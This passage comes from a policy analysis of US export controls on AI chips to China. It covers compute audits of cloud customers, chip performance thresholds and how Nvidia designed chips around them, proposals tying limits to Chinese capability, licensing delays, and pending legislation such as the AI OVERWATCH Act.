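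This kind of search might have revealed New Matrix's reported links to Wise Road, the investment firm on the Entity List. Software can find such links only if it has current records. It also cannot predict which customers a genuine company will take on after the sale.

A separate audit would check whether the exporter had screened customers properly, so that BIS depended less on the exporter's own account. An independent reviewer would examine the screening files, and BIS would compare them by computer with licences and shipping records to find customers whose files were missing.

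### Auditing rented computing power

Cloud companies already record which customers use their chips and for how long, because they need to bill them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the use of such records as "currently deployable". An auditor could use them to estimate the total number of calculations that a customer has run:

total operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips

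If a customer rented 1,000 H200s for 30 days and used 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the total would be:

989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations

This shows how much work the chips did, but not what it was for. A video company and a military contractor could produce identical totals. A customer could also split its work among several cloud companies, so auditors would need to combine those companies' records.

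The EAR did not directly regulate cloud access when Avellar and Grunewald wrote their paper, and they presented these audits mainly as preparation for future rules. The November 2026 rule gave the audits an immediate use. Its threshold is based on the computing power available to Chinese customers, so an auditor would count the chips allocated to those customers at any one time. Monthly totals would be more useful for detecting the training of a large model.

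Software can also help distinguish types of computing work. Ansari reports that programs using data on power consumption, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Researchers have not systematically tested these programs against customers who try to disguise their work. Even a perfectly accurate program would only distinguish AI training from other computing, and would not show whether the training was for military or civilian use.

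Meters built into chips could give more reliable counts, but they are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and another four years before enough chips in use had them. The meters would not show the purpose of a calculation either.

### Private auditors

BIS has too few officers to do all this itself. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the bureau accredit private auditors to inspect data centres, review customer screening and examine cloud records. No such system exists yet, although independent American laboratories test chips before export under the January 2026 rule.

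Auditors may go easy on companies that choose and pay them. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by holding auditors to the independence rules it already has for the laboratories, assigning auditors itself, and having its own officers repeat a sample of their inspections.

The alleged scheme in the Super Micro case shows how thorough auditors would have to be. Prosecutors say the defendants put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who represents the company and making sure the equipment works. Auditors can also identify a running chip by its cryptographic key, which is much harder to fake than a sticker.

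### Objections in the market and in Beijing

*Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, published in December 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes mandatory location features. It argues that the features would put off customers even in friendly countries, who might worry that a future US government could use them as leverage. It also argues that the features would help Beijing claim that American chips contain "backdoors", or hidden ways for outsiders to get in.

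In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

One reply is that a response-delay check reveals only a chip's rough location and does not need access to the customer's data or programs. That may satisfy a data-centre operator in Malaysia, but it is less likely to satisfy Chinese officials, who would have to trust American software on chips they already suspect.

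As a compromise, ITIF suggests that licences require companies in countries of concern to turn on location software, which would remain optional for buyers elsewhere. But smugglers usually buy through companies in third countries, so this would leave out many of the chips most likely to be smuggled. It would mainly cover licensed buyers in China, where response-delay checks are least precise.

Private auditors could face the same obstacle as US officials. The Ministry of Commerce's 2007 restriction applied to visits by foreign governments, but Beijing could easily regard a BIS-accredited auditor as working for one. Auditors could do some of the work from abroad, such as searching corporate records and reviewing exporters' files, but they would need a Chinese cloud company's cooperation to examine its billing records.

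The United States could make that cooperation a condition of each licence. This would give Chinese buyers a reason to agree, as VEU status did, but it would work only if they wanted the chips enough and Beijing allowed them to cooperate.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would go further by making the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, the latest step reported. It would still have to pass the House and Senate before going to the president.

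The bill would leave the department some choice of technique. It calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law and does not prescribe response-delay checks. Unlike ITIF's compromise, it would cover chips sold to Malaysia or Singapore as well as those licensed for China. It would not require anyone to verify what the chips were doing.

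## How chip performance limits are set and revised

Vetting a buyer or checking a chip's location matters only if the chip is powerful enough to be controlled. BIS uses numerical limits to decide which chips are, and Nvidia has twice designed chips for China that fell just below those limits.

### The October 2022 test

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

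- its processing power, on the measure BIS now calls TPP, was at least 4,800
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more

Connection speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

BIS seems to have built the test around Nvidia's A100. That chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 4,992, and its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

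Because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing only the connections. The A800 was an A100 with connections of 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was a similarly modified H100. The H800's TPP was 15,832, more than three times the limit, yet Nvidia could sell it to most Chinese customers without a licence. Developers could partly make up for the slower connections with better software, as DeepSeek did when it tailored its models to the H800. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked its sale.

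### The October 2023 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed connection speed from the test, so a seller could no longer escape by reducing it. (In reply to one comment BIS said it was keeping the measure, but it does not appear in the new definition of a controlled chip.) The new test combined TPP with a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

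The die is the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits. BIS also clarified how to count operations for TPP, because companies had complained that the 2022 rule did not define "operation" and that different sellers could calculate different scores for the same chip. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third now counts as two operations.

A chip for data centres now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. For somewhat weaker chips, the seller could notify BIS and wait 25 days while officials decided whether it could export without a licence. This applied to chips with:

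- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

BIS added performance density to stop buyers from assembling the computing power of a restricted chip out of several smaller ones. Suppose Nvidia cut the A100's design into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04 because computing power and area would shrink in proportion. All three would need a licence. If Nvidia cut the design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and the density test would not apply, but the buyer would have to connect four chips to replace one.

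A seller could also lower a chip's density by spreading the same computing power over more silicon, but this is expensive because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. The formula also does not count silicon made with older, flat transistors, so a seller cannot use it to add area cheaply. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of modern silicon to avoid the notification requirement, nearly twice the area of the A100.

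The new test covered the A800, the H800 and Intel's Gaudi2. *All In*, an analysis of the rule by the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that the density limit of 5.92 was just below the A100's 6.04. It interprets the rule as a warning to chip companies not to bother designing high-performance chips for China.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia designed another one anyway. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of about 814 square millimetres:

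296 × 8 = 2,368 TPP

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91 performance density

The H20 was therefore just under the TPP of 2,400 and the density of 3.2 at which Nvidia would have had to notify BIS.

Nvidia had cut the H20's processing power to 15% of the H100's but given it faster memory, with a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second against the H100's 3,350. It kept the H100's full connection speed of 900 gigabytes per second. The 2023 test counted neither memory bandwidth nor connection speed. The omission of memory bandwidth was serious for inference, which means running a trained model. The Institute for Progress says the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, close to its 19% advantage in memory bandwidth.

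BIS had aimed its test mainly at training. Inference later became more important for developing models, as well as for using them, because developers began having models generate training data and practise solving problems.

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the limit was 3.3 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory's area. The limit applied to memory sold separately, but not to memory already packaged with a processor. Samsung could therefore no longer sell Huawei advanced memory for its AI chips, but Nvidia could still sell Chinese companies H20 chips containing fast memory.

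The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by letter instead of publishing a new performance limit. The Institute for Progress reports that the government told Nvidia the exports violated a separate restriction on chips for supercomputers. The institute had calculated that a data centre with more than about 2,700 H20s would count as a supercomputer, and Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million.

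Triolo says in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that BIS never published the performance criteria it used in 2025. Without them, a company could not calculate in advance whether a new design would be acceptable.

### The January 2026 ceilings

BIS uses the ceilings in the January 2026 rule to decide which applications to review case by case, not which chips need a licence. It now counts memory bandwidth, as the Institute for Progress had recommended, but not connection speed or performance density.

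In the table, the TPP and density values for chips come from Nvidia's published speeds and from die areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the others. A dash means the test does not count the feature.

| Limit or chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 limit | 4,800 | – | 600 | – | Licence needed at or above both |
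| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | About 2,000 | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | About 2,000 | No licence until the October 2023 rule |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence until the October 2023 rule |
| October 2023 limit | 4,800, or 1,600 for dense chips | 5.92 for chips below 4,800 TPP | – | – | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence until April 2025 |
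| January 2026 ceilings | 21,000 | – | – | 6,500 | Case-by-case review below both |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |

The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H800, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped Nvidia from selling in 2023, but its connections to other chips are more than twice as fast and its memory bandwidth is 43% higher. In BIS's announcement of the January rule, Jeffrey Kessler said export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". However, the ceilings are fixed numbers and do not rise when Nvidia releases a new chip.

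### The computer limits of the 1990s

US officials had already struggled in the 1990s to keep performance limits on exports of high-performance computers up to date. They measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1995 the Clinton administration set limits of 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers in a group of countries that included China.

Ordinary computers soon reached the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as powerful enough to fall under the export controls. The government raised the civilian limit to 12,300 that year, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. The last figure was about 27 times the 1995 limit.

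Triolo writes that most technical limits changed little from year to year in the early years of export controls. The limits on computers were an exception, and BIS still raises the limit that replaced them. A company commenting on the 2022 chip rule noted that this limit, which covers the combined performance of a computer's processors, was about to rise from 29 to 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure of calculating speed.

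The limits rose in the 1990s because computers that had once been rare became ordinary office equipment. By contrast, the jump from the 2023 licence limit to the 2026 ceiling came while the H200 was still a specialised product that no Chinese company could match.

### Three ways to choose a limit

Officials can set a limit as a fixed number, as a distance behind the best American chip, or by comparison with the best Chinese chip.

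A fixed number lets the American lead grow without any new rule. In 2022 the limit of 4,800 was just below the A100's TPP. Nvidia's B200 now has a TPP of about 36,000, or 7.5 times the limit. But Chinese chips can overtake a fixed number too. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, say the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, which they call China's best chip. That implies the following figures for the 910C:

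15,832 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 12,000 TPP

4,800 ÷ 1.5 = 3,200 gigabytes per second

The 910C is about two and a half times as powerful as the weakest chips that need a licence under the 4,800 limit. China can already match those weaker chips itself, so refusing to sell them would no longer limit the performance it can reach, although it could still limit how many chips it has.

If officials instead keep the limit a certain distance behind the best American chip, it rises as American chips improve, regardless of China's progress. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used this reasoning to defend selling China Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, the H20. The administration has also reportedly planned to allow sales of chips about 18 months behind the state of the art.

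A limit based on the best Chinese chip would currently be much lower. If it were set at the 910C's level, the H200 would exceed it on both TPP and memory bandwidth, and the H20 would exceed it only on memory bandwidth.

### Sullivan and the "sliding scale"

Before 2022, American officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in important technologies, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan. When the first Trump administration restricted sales to Chinese chipmakers in 2018, for example, it cut off only some of the newest equipment and targeted particular companies.

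Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected this approach three weeks before BIS announced the October 2022 controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he called it a "sliding scale" and said it no longer suited the strategic environment. He argued that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" because so many other technologies, including military ones, depended on advanced logic and memory chips.

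Under a sliding scale, China gets better American chips every time the United States moves ahead. A two-year lead does not help much if chips two years behind already let China build the weapons or surveillance systems that worry Washington. Sullivan's policy was instead to make the lead "as large as possible", but that phrase sets no numerical limit, so BIS still had to decide which chips were too powerful. Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, argues that the policy never clearly defined "advanced" technology and that officials therefore kept extending the controls.

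Within days of the speech, William Reinsch, a trade specialist at CSIS, objected in the center's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American technology companies, which use export revenue to pay for innovation. Another critic told BIS that the United States would struggle to keep such a large lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies. BIS answered that it was discussing the controls with allies and would regularly reconsider the limits.

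Triolo wants to return to a sliding scale, with regular updates and advice from industry. He suggests redefining the cutting edge as Nvidia's Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, or the later Feynman generation. That would presumably make it possible to sell China Blackwell chips such as the B200, which has about three times the 910C's TPP. Any Chinese company that could buy enough B200s would still be held back less by the gap between US chips and China's own.

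### Moolenaar's rolling threshold

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, proposed tying the performance limit to Chinese chips. He called the plan a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

Each year, US intelligence agencies would assess which chips China could make and how many. BIS would then allow exports of chips that were at most a "marginal improvement" on the best one China could produce in commercial quantities. It would compare chips on TPP, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth. This would close the gaps that Nvidia used for the H800 and H20, because a chip that was too fast on one measure could not qualify by being slower on another. The letter does not specify how large a marginal improvement could be, but the H200's advantage of 32% in processing power and 50%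 in memory bandwidth would be hard to call marginal.

Moolenaar also proposed holding China's total computing power to 10% of America's, counting both the chips China makes and those it imports. Without such a cap, China could buy enough weaker chips to make up for their lower quality. He wanted the same technical limit to apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies.

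He said he wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips while limiting what they could do with them. An American chip slightly better than Huawei's might still attract Huawei's customers, but it would not give them performance that Chinese chipmakers would need several years to match.

### The 8 or 9 to 1 proposal

Phillips-Robins and Tan, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, make a similar proposal. Phillips-Robins advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo while the Biden administration was tightening the chip controls. Both accept that the Trump administration wants to export chips and ask how it could do so without giving up most of the American lead.

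They would let companies sell chips that match the best ones widely available from Chinese manufacturers, but not marginally better ones, which Moolenaar would allow. They are less strict on quantity, and suggest keeping total American computing power at about eight or nine times China's, counting the chips China makes itself.

They estimate that the current ratio is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. This range matters a great deal. If the ratio is 12 to 1, a target of 8 to 1 would let China's total grow by half even if America's did not grow at all:

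12 ÷ 8 = 1.5

If the ratio is already 9 to 1, the same target would allow growth of only 12.5%, and Moolenaar's cap would allow no exports until America's total had grown faster than China's.

By comparison, Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the January 2026 rule's 50% cap could allow as many as two million H200 sales.

### How many chips each ratio would allow

Moolenaar's letter says American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips in 2025. Suppose that every chip counts equally, that Huawei is the only Chinese manufacturer, and that officials consider only chips added that year. A ratio of 10 to 1 would then give China a total of 1.4 million chips:

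14,000,000 ÷ 10 = 1,400,000

Officials would subtract Huawei's production to find how many chips American companies could export. The Commerce Department projected that Huawei would make up to 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

| US-to-China ratio | China's total | Exports if Huawei made 200,000 | Exports if Huawei made 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
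| 10 to 1 (Moolenaar) | 1,400,000 | 1,200,000 | 600,000 |
| 9 to 1 (Phillips-Robins and Tan) | 1,555,556 | 1,355,556 | 755,556 |
| 8 to 1 (Phillips-Robins and Tan) | 1,750,000 | 1,550,000 | 950,000 |

The choice between the two estimates of Huawei's output changes the result by 600,000 chips, while changing the ratio from 10:1 to 8:1 changes it by only 350,000. On these figures, the 879,868 chips BIS had approved by May 2026 would be within Moolenaar's quantity cap under the lower estimate but above it under the higher one.

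In practice, officials would have to weight chips by their power. If the average American chip were twice as powerful as the average Chinese or exported chip, the 10 to 1 cap would allow China 2.8 million of the weaker chips. Exports could then reach 2.6 million or 2 million, depending on how many chips Huawei made. Counting smuggled chips would reduce the allowance, as would counting chips from earlier years if China's existing stock were already more than a tenth of America's.

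### Estimating what China makes

The two estimates of Huawei's output may differ partly because they measure different things. The Commerce Department's figure, as Moolenaar gives it, covers chips that Huawei could make domestically. But according to the Institute for Progress, Huawei had also used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies made by TSMC in Taiwan, and stockpiled foreign memory. The institute estimated that these supplies might be enough for about a million 910Cs. Chips made from the Taiwanese dies would be included in a count of finished chips but not in a count of China's own manufacturing.

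The same question affects the quality limit. If Huawei could build the 910C in large numbers only with dies from Taiwan, officials would have to decide whether it counted as a chip China could produce domestically. Excluding it could leave a much weaker chip as the reference point.

Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that intelligence agencies are well suited to this kind of commercial research. They also object to setting the ratio only once a year, because a mistake could lead BIS to approve or block a year's worth of orders. Correcting the estimate the following year would not bring back chips already sold, which might run for several more years. They suggest using industry sources as well and deciding in advance which mistake would be worse. Officials who worry more about exporting too much should choose a stricter ratio.

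China would also have reasons to mislead the people making the estimates. American companies could sell it more powerful chips if it exaggerated the performance of its best chip, and more chips if it hid some of its production. Both proposals guard against exaggerated performance by ignoring prototypes that China cannot make in commercial quantities, but hidden production would be harder to detect.

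## Adjustable controls or stable rules

Moolenaar's rolling threshold would change every year by design. Supporters of adjustable controls argue that limits have to change as chips improve, while most companies that sell chips want limits they can plan around for several years.

### Why limits might need to move

The H800 and H20 show how quickly a seller can design around a fixed limit. By the Institute for Progress's dates, Nvidia had the H800 on the market less than six months after BIS published the October 2022 test. New uses can also change which chip features matter, as when inference made memory bandwidth more important.

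A limit can be out of date when it is published. Triolo notes that the October 2022 controls treated processors made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology as advanced, although leading manufacturers had already moved on to 7 and 5 nanometres. Regular updates could therefore loosen controls as well as tighten them.

Some supporters also see value in surprise. If BIS announced in January that a lower limit would apply from July, Chinese companies would have six months to stock up, and Nvidia could use that time to design a chip just below the new limit. But if BIS keeps its plans secret, outsiders cannot point out mistakes beforehand, such as the 2022 rule's failure to define an "operation".

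### Why companies want limits to stay put

Mary Thornton of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, told a BIS advisory committee in 2023 that uncertainty about future controls was "at an all-time high". According to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at ‘All Time High,’ Chip Industry Official Says*, she said companies had to consider what regulations would look like "several years out". This concern applies more to completely new chips than to modified ones like the H800, which Nvidia could produce in months.

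Thornton also said that foreign customers were designing American chips out of their products because of export controls, "or even the rumor" of them. Samsung and SK Hynix's tests of Chinese chipmaking tools may be an example. In *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), the commentator Imran Khalid describes the tests as partly a hedge against Washington cutting off spare parts for American machines. Neither company has decided to use the Chinese tools on a large scale.

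Frequent changes also make it hard for even willing allies to match US restrictions, because they have their own laws and procedures. Thornton complained that Japan and the Netherlands had not copied American restrictions on the support that US citizens and companies give advanced Chinese chip factories, though those governments may have disagreed with the policy.

If officials can change a limit at will, companies and foreign governments have a reason to lobby and bargain with them. They also lobby over a fixed limit, but mainly when officials are writing it.

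### Rules, standards and their costs

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed a similar choice in *Rules Versus Standards*, a 1992 article on the economics of law. A rule settles in advance what the law requires, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, leaves an official to decide afterwards what was excessive.

Kaplow argued that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply and obey. A rule is therefore worth the effort when it will govern many similar cases. In export control, a TPP limit is a rule and case-by-case review of a buyer is a standard. A formula falls somewhere in between:

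| | Fixed TPP limit | Case-by-case review | Formula reset each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to write | High, because officials must choose a number that will suit future chips | Low | High at first, with a new assessment every year |
| Cost to apply | Low | High, because officials must investigate each buyer | Low once officials publish the year's limit |
| Cost to obey | Low | High, because the seller must gather evidence and predict the decision | Low for this year's sales, higher for chips still in development |

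On this reasoning, it makes sense for the January 2026 rule to use numbers to assess chips and judgement to assess buyers. Nvidia sells huge quantities of a few chip models, but its customers differ in ways that cannot be measured numerically.

Each time officials revise a rule, they have to redraft it and companies have to learn the new version. A limit that lasts one year also governs fewer sales than one that lasts five, so the same work covers fewer cases. Standards adapt to new technology without officials having to rewrite them, but sellers may not notice when officials start applying them differently.

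### Harm from uncertainty and harm from refusal

When BIS widened the military end-user rule in 2020, CSIS said the change could hurt exporters by leaving them unsure how officials would apply the rule, or by leading officials to refuse licences they would previously have granted. CSIS expected the uncertainty to fade, and thought that large numbers of refusals would do more harm.

The two can be separated with a simple example. Suppose a company must decide now whether to spend $100 million making chips for China. It can sell them there for $150 million if it gets a licence, but only for $40 million elsewhere if it does not. If *p* is the probability of approval, its expected profit in millions of dollars is:

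50*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 60

The company breaks even when *p* is about 55%. If it puts the chance of approval at 50%, it will not make the chips. If officials would have approved the sale, the company loses a $50 million profit solely because of uncertainty, and the United States gains no security benefit that officials thought worth blocking the sale for. If the company is too optimistic and officials refuse, it loses $60 million on chips it would not have made under a clear ban.

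A presumption of denial can therefore be easier to plan for than a promise to consider each case, although it blocks more sales. CSIS's prediction that uncertainty would fade also depends on officials deciding similar cases alike for long enough that exporters can see a pattern.

### Private letters and the H20

BIS can impose a new licence requirement on a company without publishing a rule. It sends the company an "is informed" letter identifying a particular export that now needs a licence, even if the item is not on the control list. BIS sent such letters to chip companies before announcing the October 2022 controls, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023).

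Letters are fast and give buyers little warning, but two companies with similar products may receive different instructions. A speaker at a 2023 defence industry conference complained that companies were not "being treated equally". In a 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, 38% of respondents named the increased use of letters and other non-standard tools as a major challenge.

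Triolo writes that the April 2025 restriction on the H20 was imposed through letters to Nvidia, AMD and Intel that set a presumption of denial. The administration reversed course in July, when it also lifted a licence requirement placed on chip-design software in May. ITIF concluded that the industry had "no predictable policy to plan against".

The published limits ignored the H20's fast memory, so there was a technical case for controlling the chip. But the chip was just as fast in July as in April, so changes in technology cannot explain the reversal. The episode supports the argument that limits should be updated, but not at officials' discretion each time.

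Bargaining is a more plausible explanation. Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its H20 proceeds before the licences came, and the administration suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce with China. In a November 2026 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senior Democrats accused President Trump of allowing H200 sales "in exchange for a cut", and they opened an investigation. The timing of the payments does not prove that money decided the policy. The White House says it runs the most rigorous export control system in modern history.

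### Slower licences in 2025 and 2026

BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to official figures cited by Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, the report on the business council's survey. That is an increase of 63%, even though BIS processed nearly 20% fewer applications. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports a second survey, of technology exporters. Both found much longer waits than the official average:

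| | CSIS | US-China Business Council |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January to March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Responses | 31 | 31 |
| Length of reviews | 56% reported an average of more than 180 days | 66% had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% for one to two years |
| Comparison with the past | 78% said reviews had become longer over the previous year | 56% said comparable reviews used to take one to three months |

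Companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, and both organisations surveyed industries with an interest in faster approvals. Some companies may have taken part in both surveys. About two-thirds of CSIS's respondents were in the semiconductor industry, so their applications were probably harder than the average BIS application. The official figures nevertheless confirm that reviews slowed.

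The delays on China seem to have been partly deliberate. Several companies told CSIS that officials held applications for China at the final stage while waiting for guidance from BIS's leaders. Companies for which China was a main market reported a median review of 210 days, against 135 for the others, but the second group had only seven companies. Applications for China may also raise harder security questions.

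When officials hold a licence application without explanation, the seller loses the order, as it would after a refusal, but also has to keep its plans open and learns nothing about what officials would accept. In CSIS's survey, 85% of respondents built licensing delays into their sales plans and 20% were restructuring their operations to avoid certain controlled items.

Companies also had fewer official ways to find out what BIS was planning. BIS began restricting public sessions of its technical advisory committees in 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). Zheng reports that BIS has since cut most of its work with the committees. Several companies told CSIS that they hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. This is direct evidence that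 an opaque process favours companies that can pay for access.

### Buying before the next rule

Chinese companies have repeatedly bought chips early because they expected tighter controls. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia processors, partly out of fear of new restrictions. About $1 billion was for A800s due that year, and the rest for delivery in 2024. A year later Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory from Samsung. BIS restricted that memory in December 2024.

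These cases partly support keeping the next step secret. BIS published its October 2023 rule before most of the $5 billion order was due, so any A800s scheduled for 2024 would have needed licences. With a year's notice, buyers might have received them all.

But the companies started buying before BIS announced anything. Companies can see that a new limit is likely even if they do not know when it will come, so a government known for sudden changes gives them a reason to stock up at any time. These companies would have ordered many of the chips anyway because their demand for AI was growing, so the orders do not show how much of the buying was precautionary.

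### The rule that BIS dropped by press release

Sudden changes can also weaken the controls. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule by press release in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. GAO decided that the press release counted as a rule that the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress.

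Hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad during the year when exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. That estimate comes from a single industry source who spoke to Reuters, cited in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule undermined another rule, which covers the checks that contract chip factories make on their customers. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, this second rule did not require licences itself and relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirements. Officials who revise controls quickly may not notice such connections.

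### Scheduled reviews, waiting periods and formulas

BIS could avoid some of this disruption by setting fixed dates to review its limits. Thornton suggested publishing new controls as proposals first, so that companies could comment. Triolo wants regular updates and a permanent technical advisory process. With a schedule, companies would know when a limit might change, though not in which direction, and Chinese buyers would know when to place their orders.

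ITIF's alternative is a fixed waiting period of perhaps six or 12 months before American companies accept Chinese orders for a new chip. Sellers would know when the Chinese market would open, and Nvidia would have no reason to design special chips for it. But the waiting period would not depend on how powerful a chip was. The B200 would already have qualified, because it went on sale in about late 2024. ITIF would still ban sales to organisations on the Entity List and Section 1260H list.

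A published formula, such as Moolenaar's, would preserve more of the American lead. It would also carry less risk of stockpiling than most adjustable limits. A limit tied to the best Chinese chip would normally rise, so buyers would have more reason to wait for a better chip than to buy early. They would buy early only if they expected officials to lower their estimate of China's capabilities or tighten the cap on quantity.

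### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress could also set the limits itself. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences for advanced chips going to China, Russia and other countries of concern, and would ban sales of the most powerful ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite opposition from David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

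Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, offered a version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June. The text, Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, divides data-centre chips into two tiers:

| Tier | Main technical tests | Effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of at least 4,800, a lower TPP with high performance density, or memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s | Licence and advance notice to Congress | H20, H200 |
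| Restricted | TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 21 | BIS must refuse | B200 |

The restricted tier also includes any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets the covered tier's tests on TPP and density. Nvidia could therefore sell H200s under licence, but could not sell the same customers a new chip with half the H200's TPP. This would make it much harder to design new chips that fall just within the limit.

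At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send Congress the application and certify that the buyer does not support a country of concern's military. For a country with a military-civil fusion policy, BIS would also have to explain how the licence conditions dealt with the threat from that policy. In summer, Congress would get 60 days instead of 30. If BIS took its full 90 days, the total would be 120 days, or 150 in summer. Congress could block a sale by joint resolution, but the president could veto the resolution.

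Mast's version would also end existing licences and make BIS refuse new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a national AI strategy, for which it sets no deadline. BIS could not change the technical limits until two years after that, and then only with a majority vote of the Operating Committee and after consulting Congress. Putting stable limits into law could therefore begin with the most abrupt change yet for companies that already have licences.

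The Senate version is milder. It would ban sales of the most advanced chips for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft, and require certifications on US supply, end users and remote access before BIS could license weaker chips. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes this version as writing the January 2026 rule into law.

Senate leaders packaged the act with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment and, if they did not, apply US controls to their companies' equipment. The Dutch government objected on behalf of the equipment maker ASML, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Industry groups lobbied against the bills, although Anthropic reportedly did not join them.

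*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the measures to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three. None of them was law as of 4 December.

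A statute is harder to reverse than a letter, but it does not guarantee long-term stability. If the 18-month ban took effect in December 2026, it would expire in mid-2028, before some chips now in development went on sale. Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted "present" on the House bill, warned that "Congress is not a good regulator" and suggested that Congress hold its review at the start of an application to avoid delaying production.

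### Can a company plan on a formula?

With a formula, a company would know how officials will choose next year's limit, but not what the limit will be. That is probably enough to sell an existing chip. If BIS published the limit each January, Nvidia would know whether the H200 qualified for the next 12 months and could order production accordingly.

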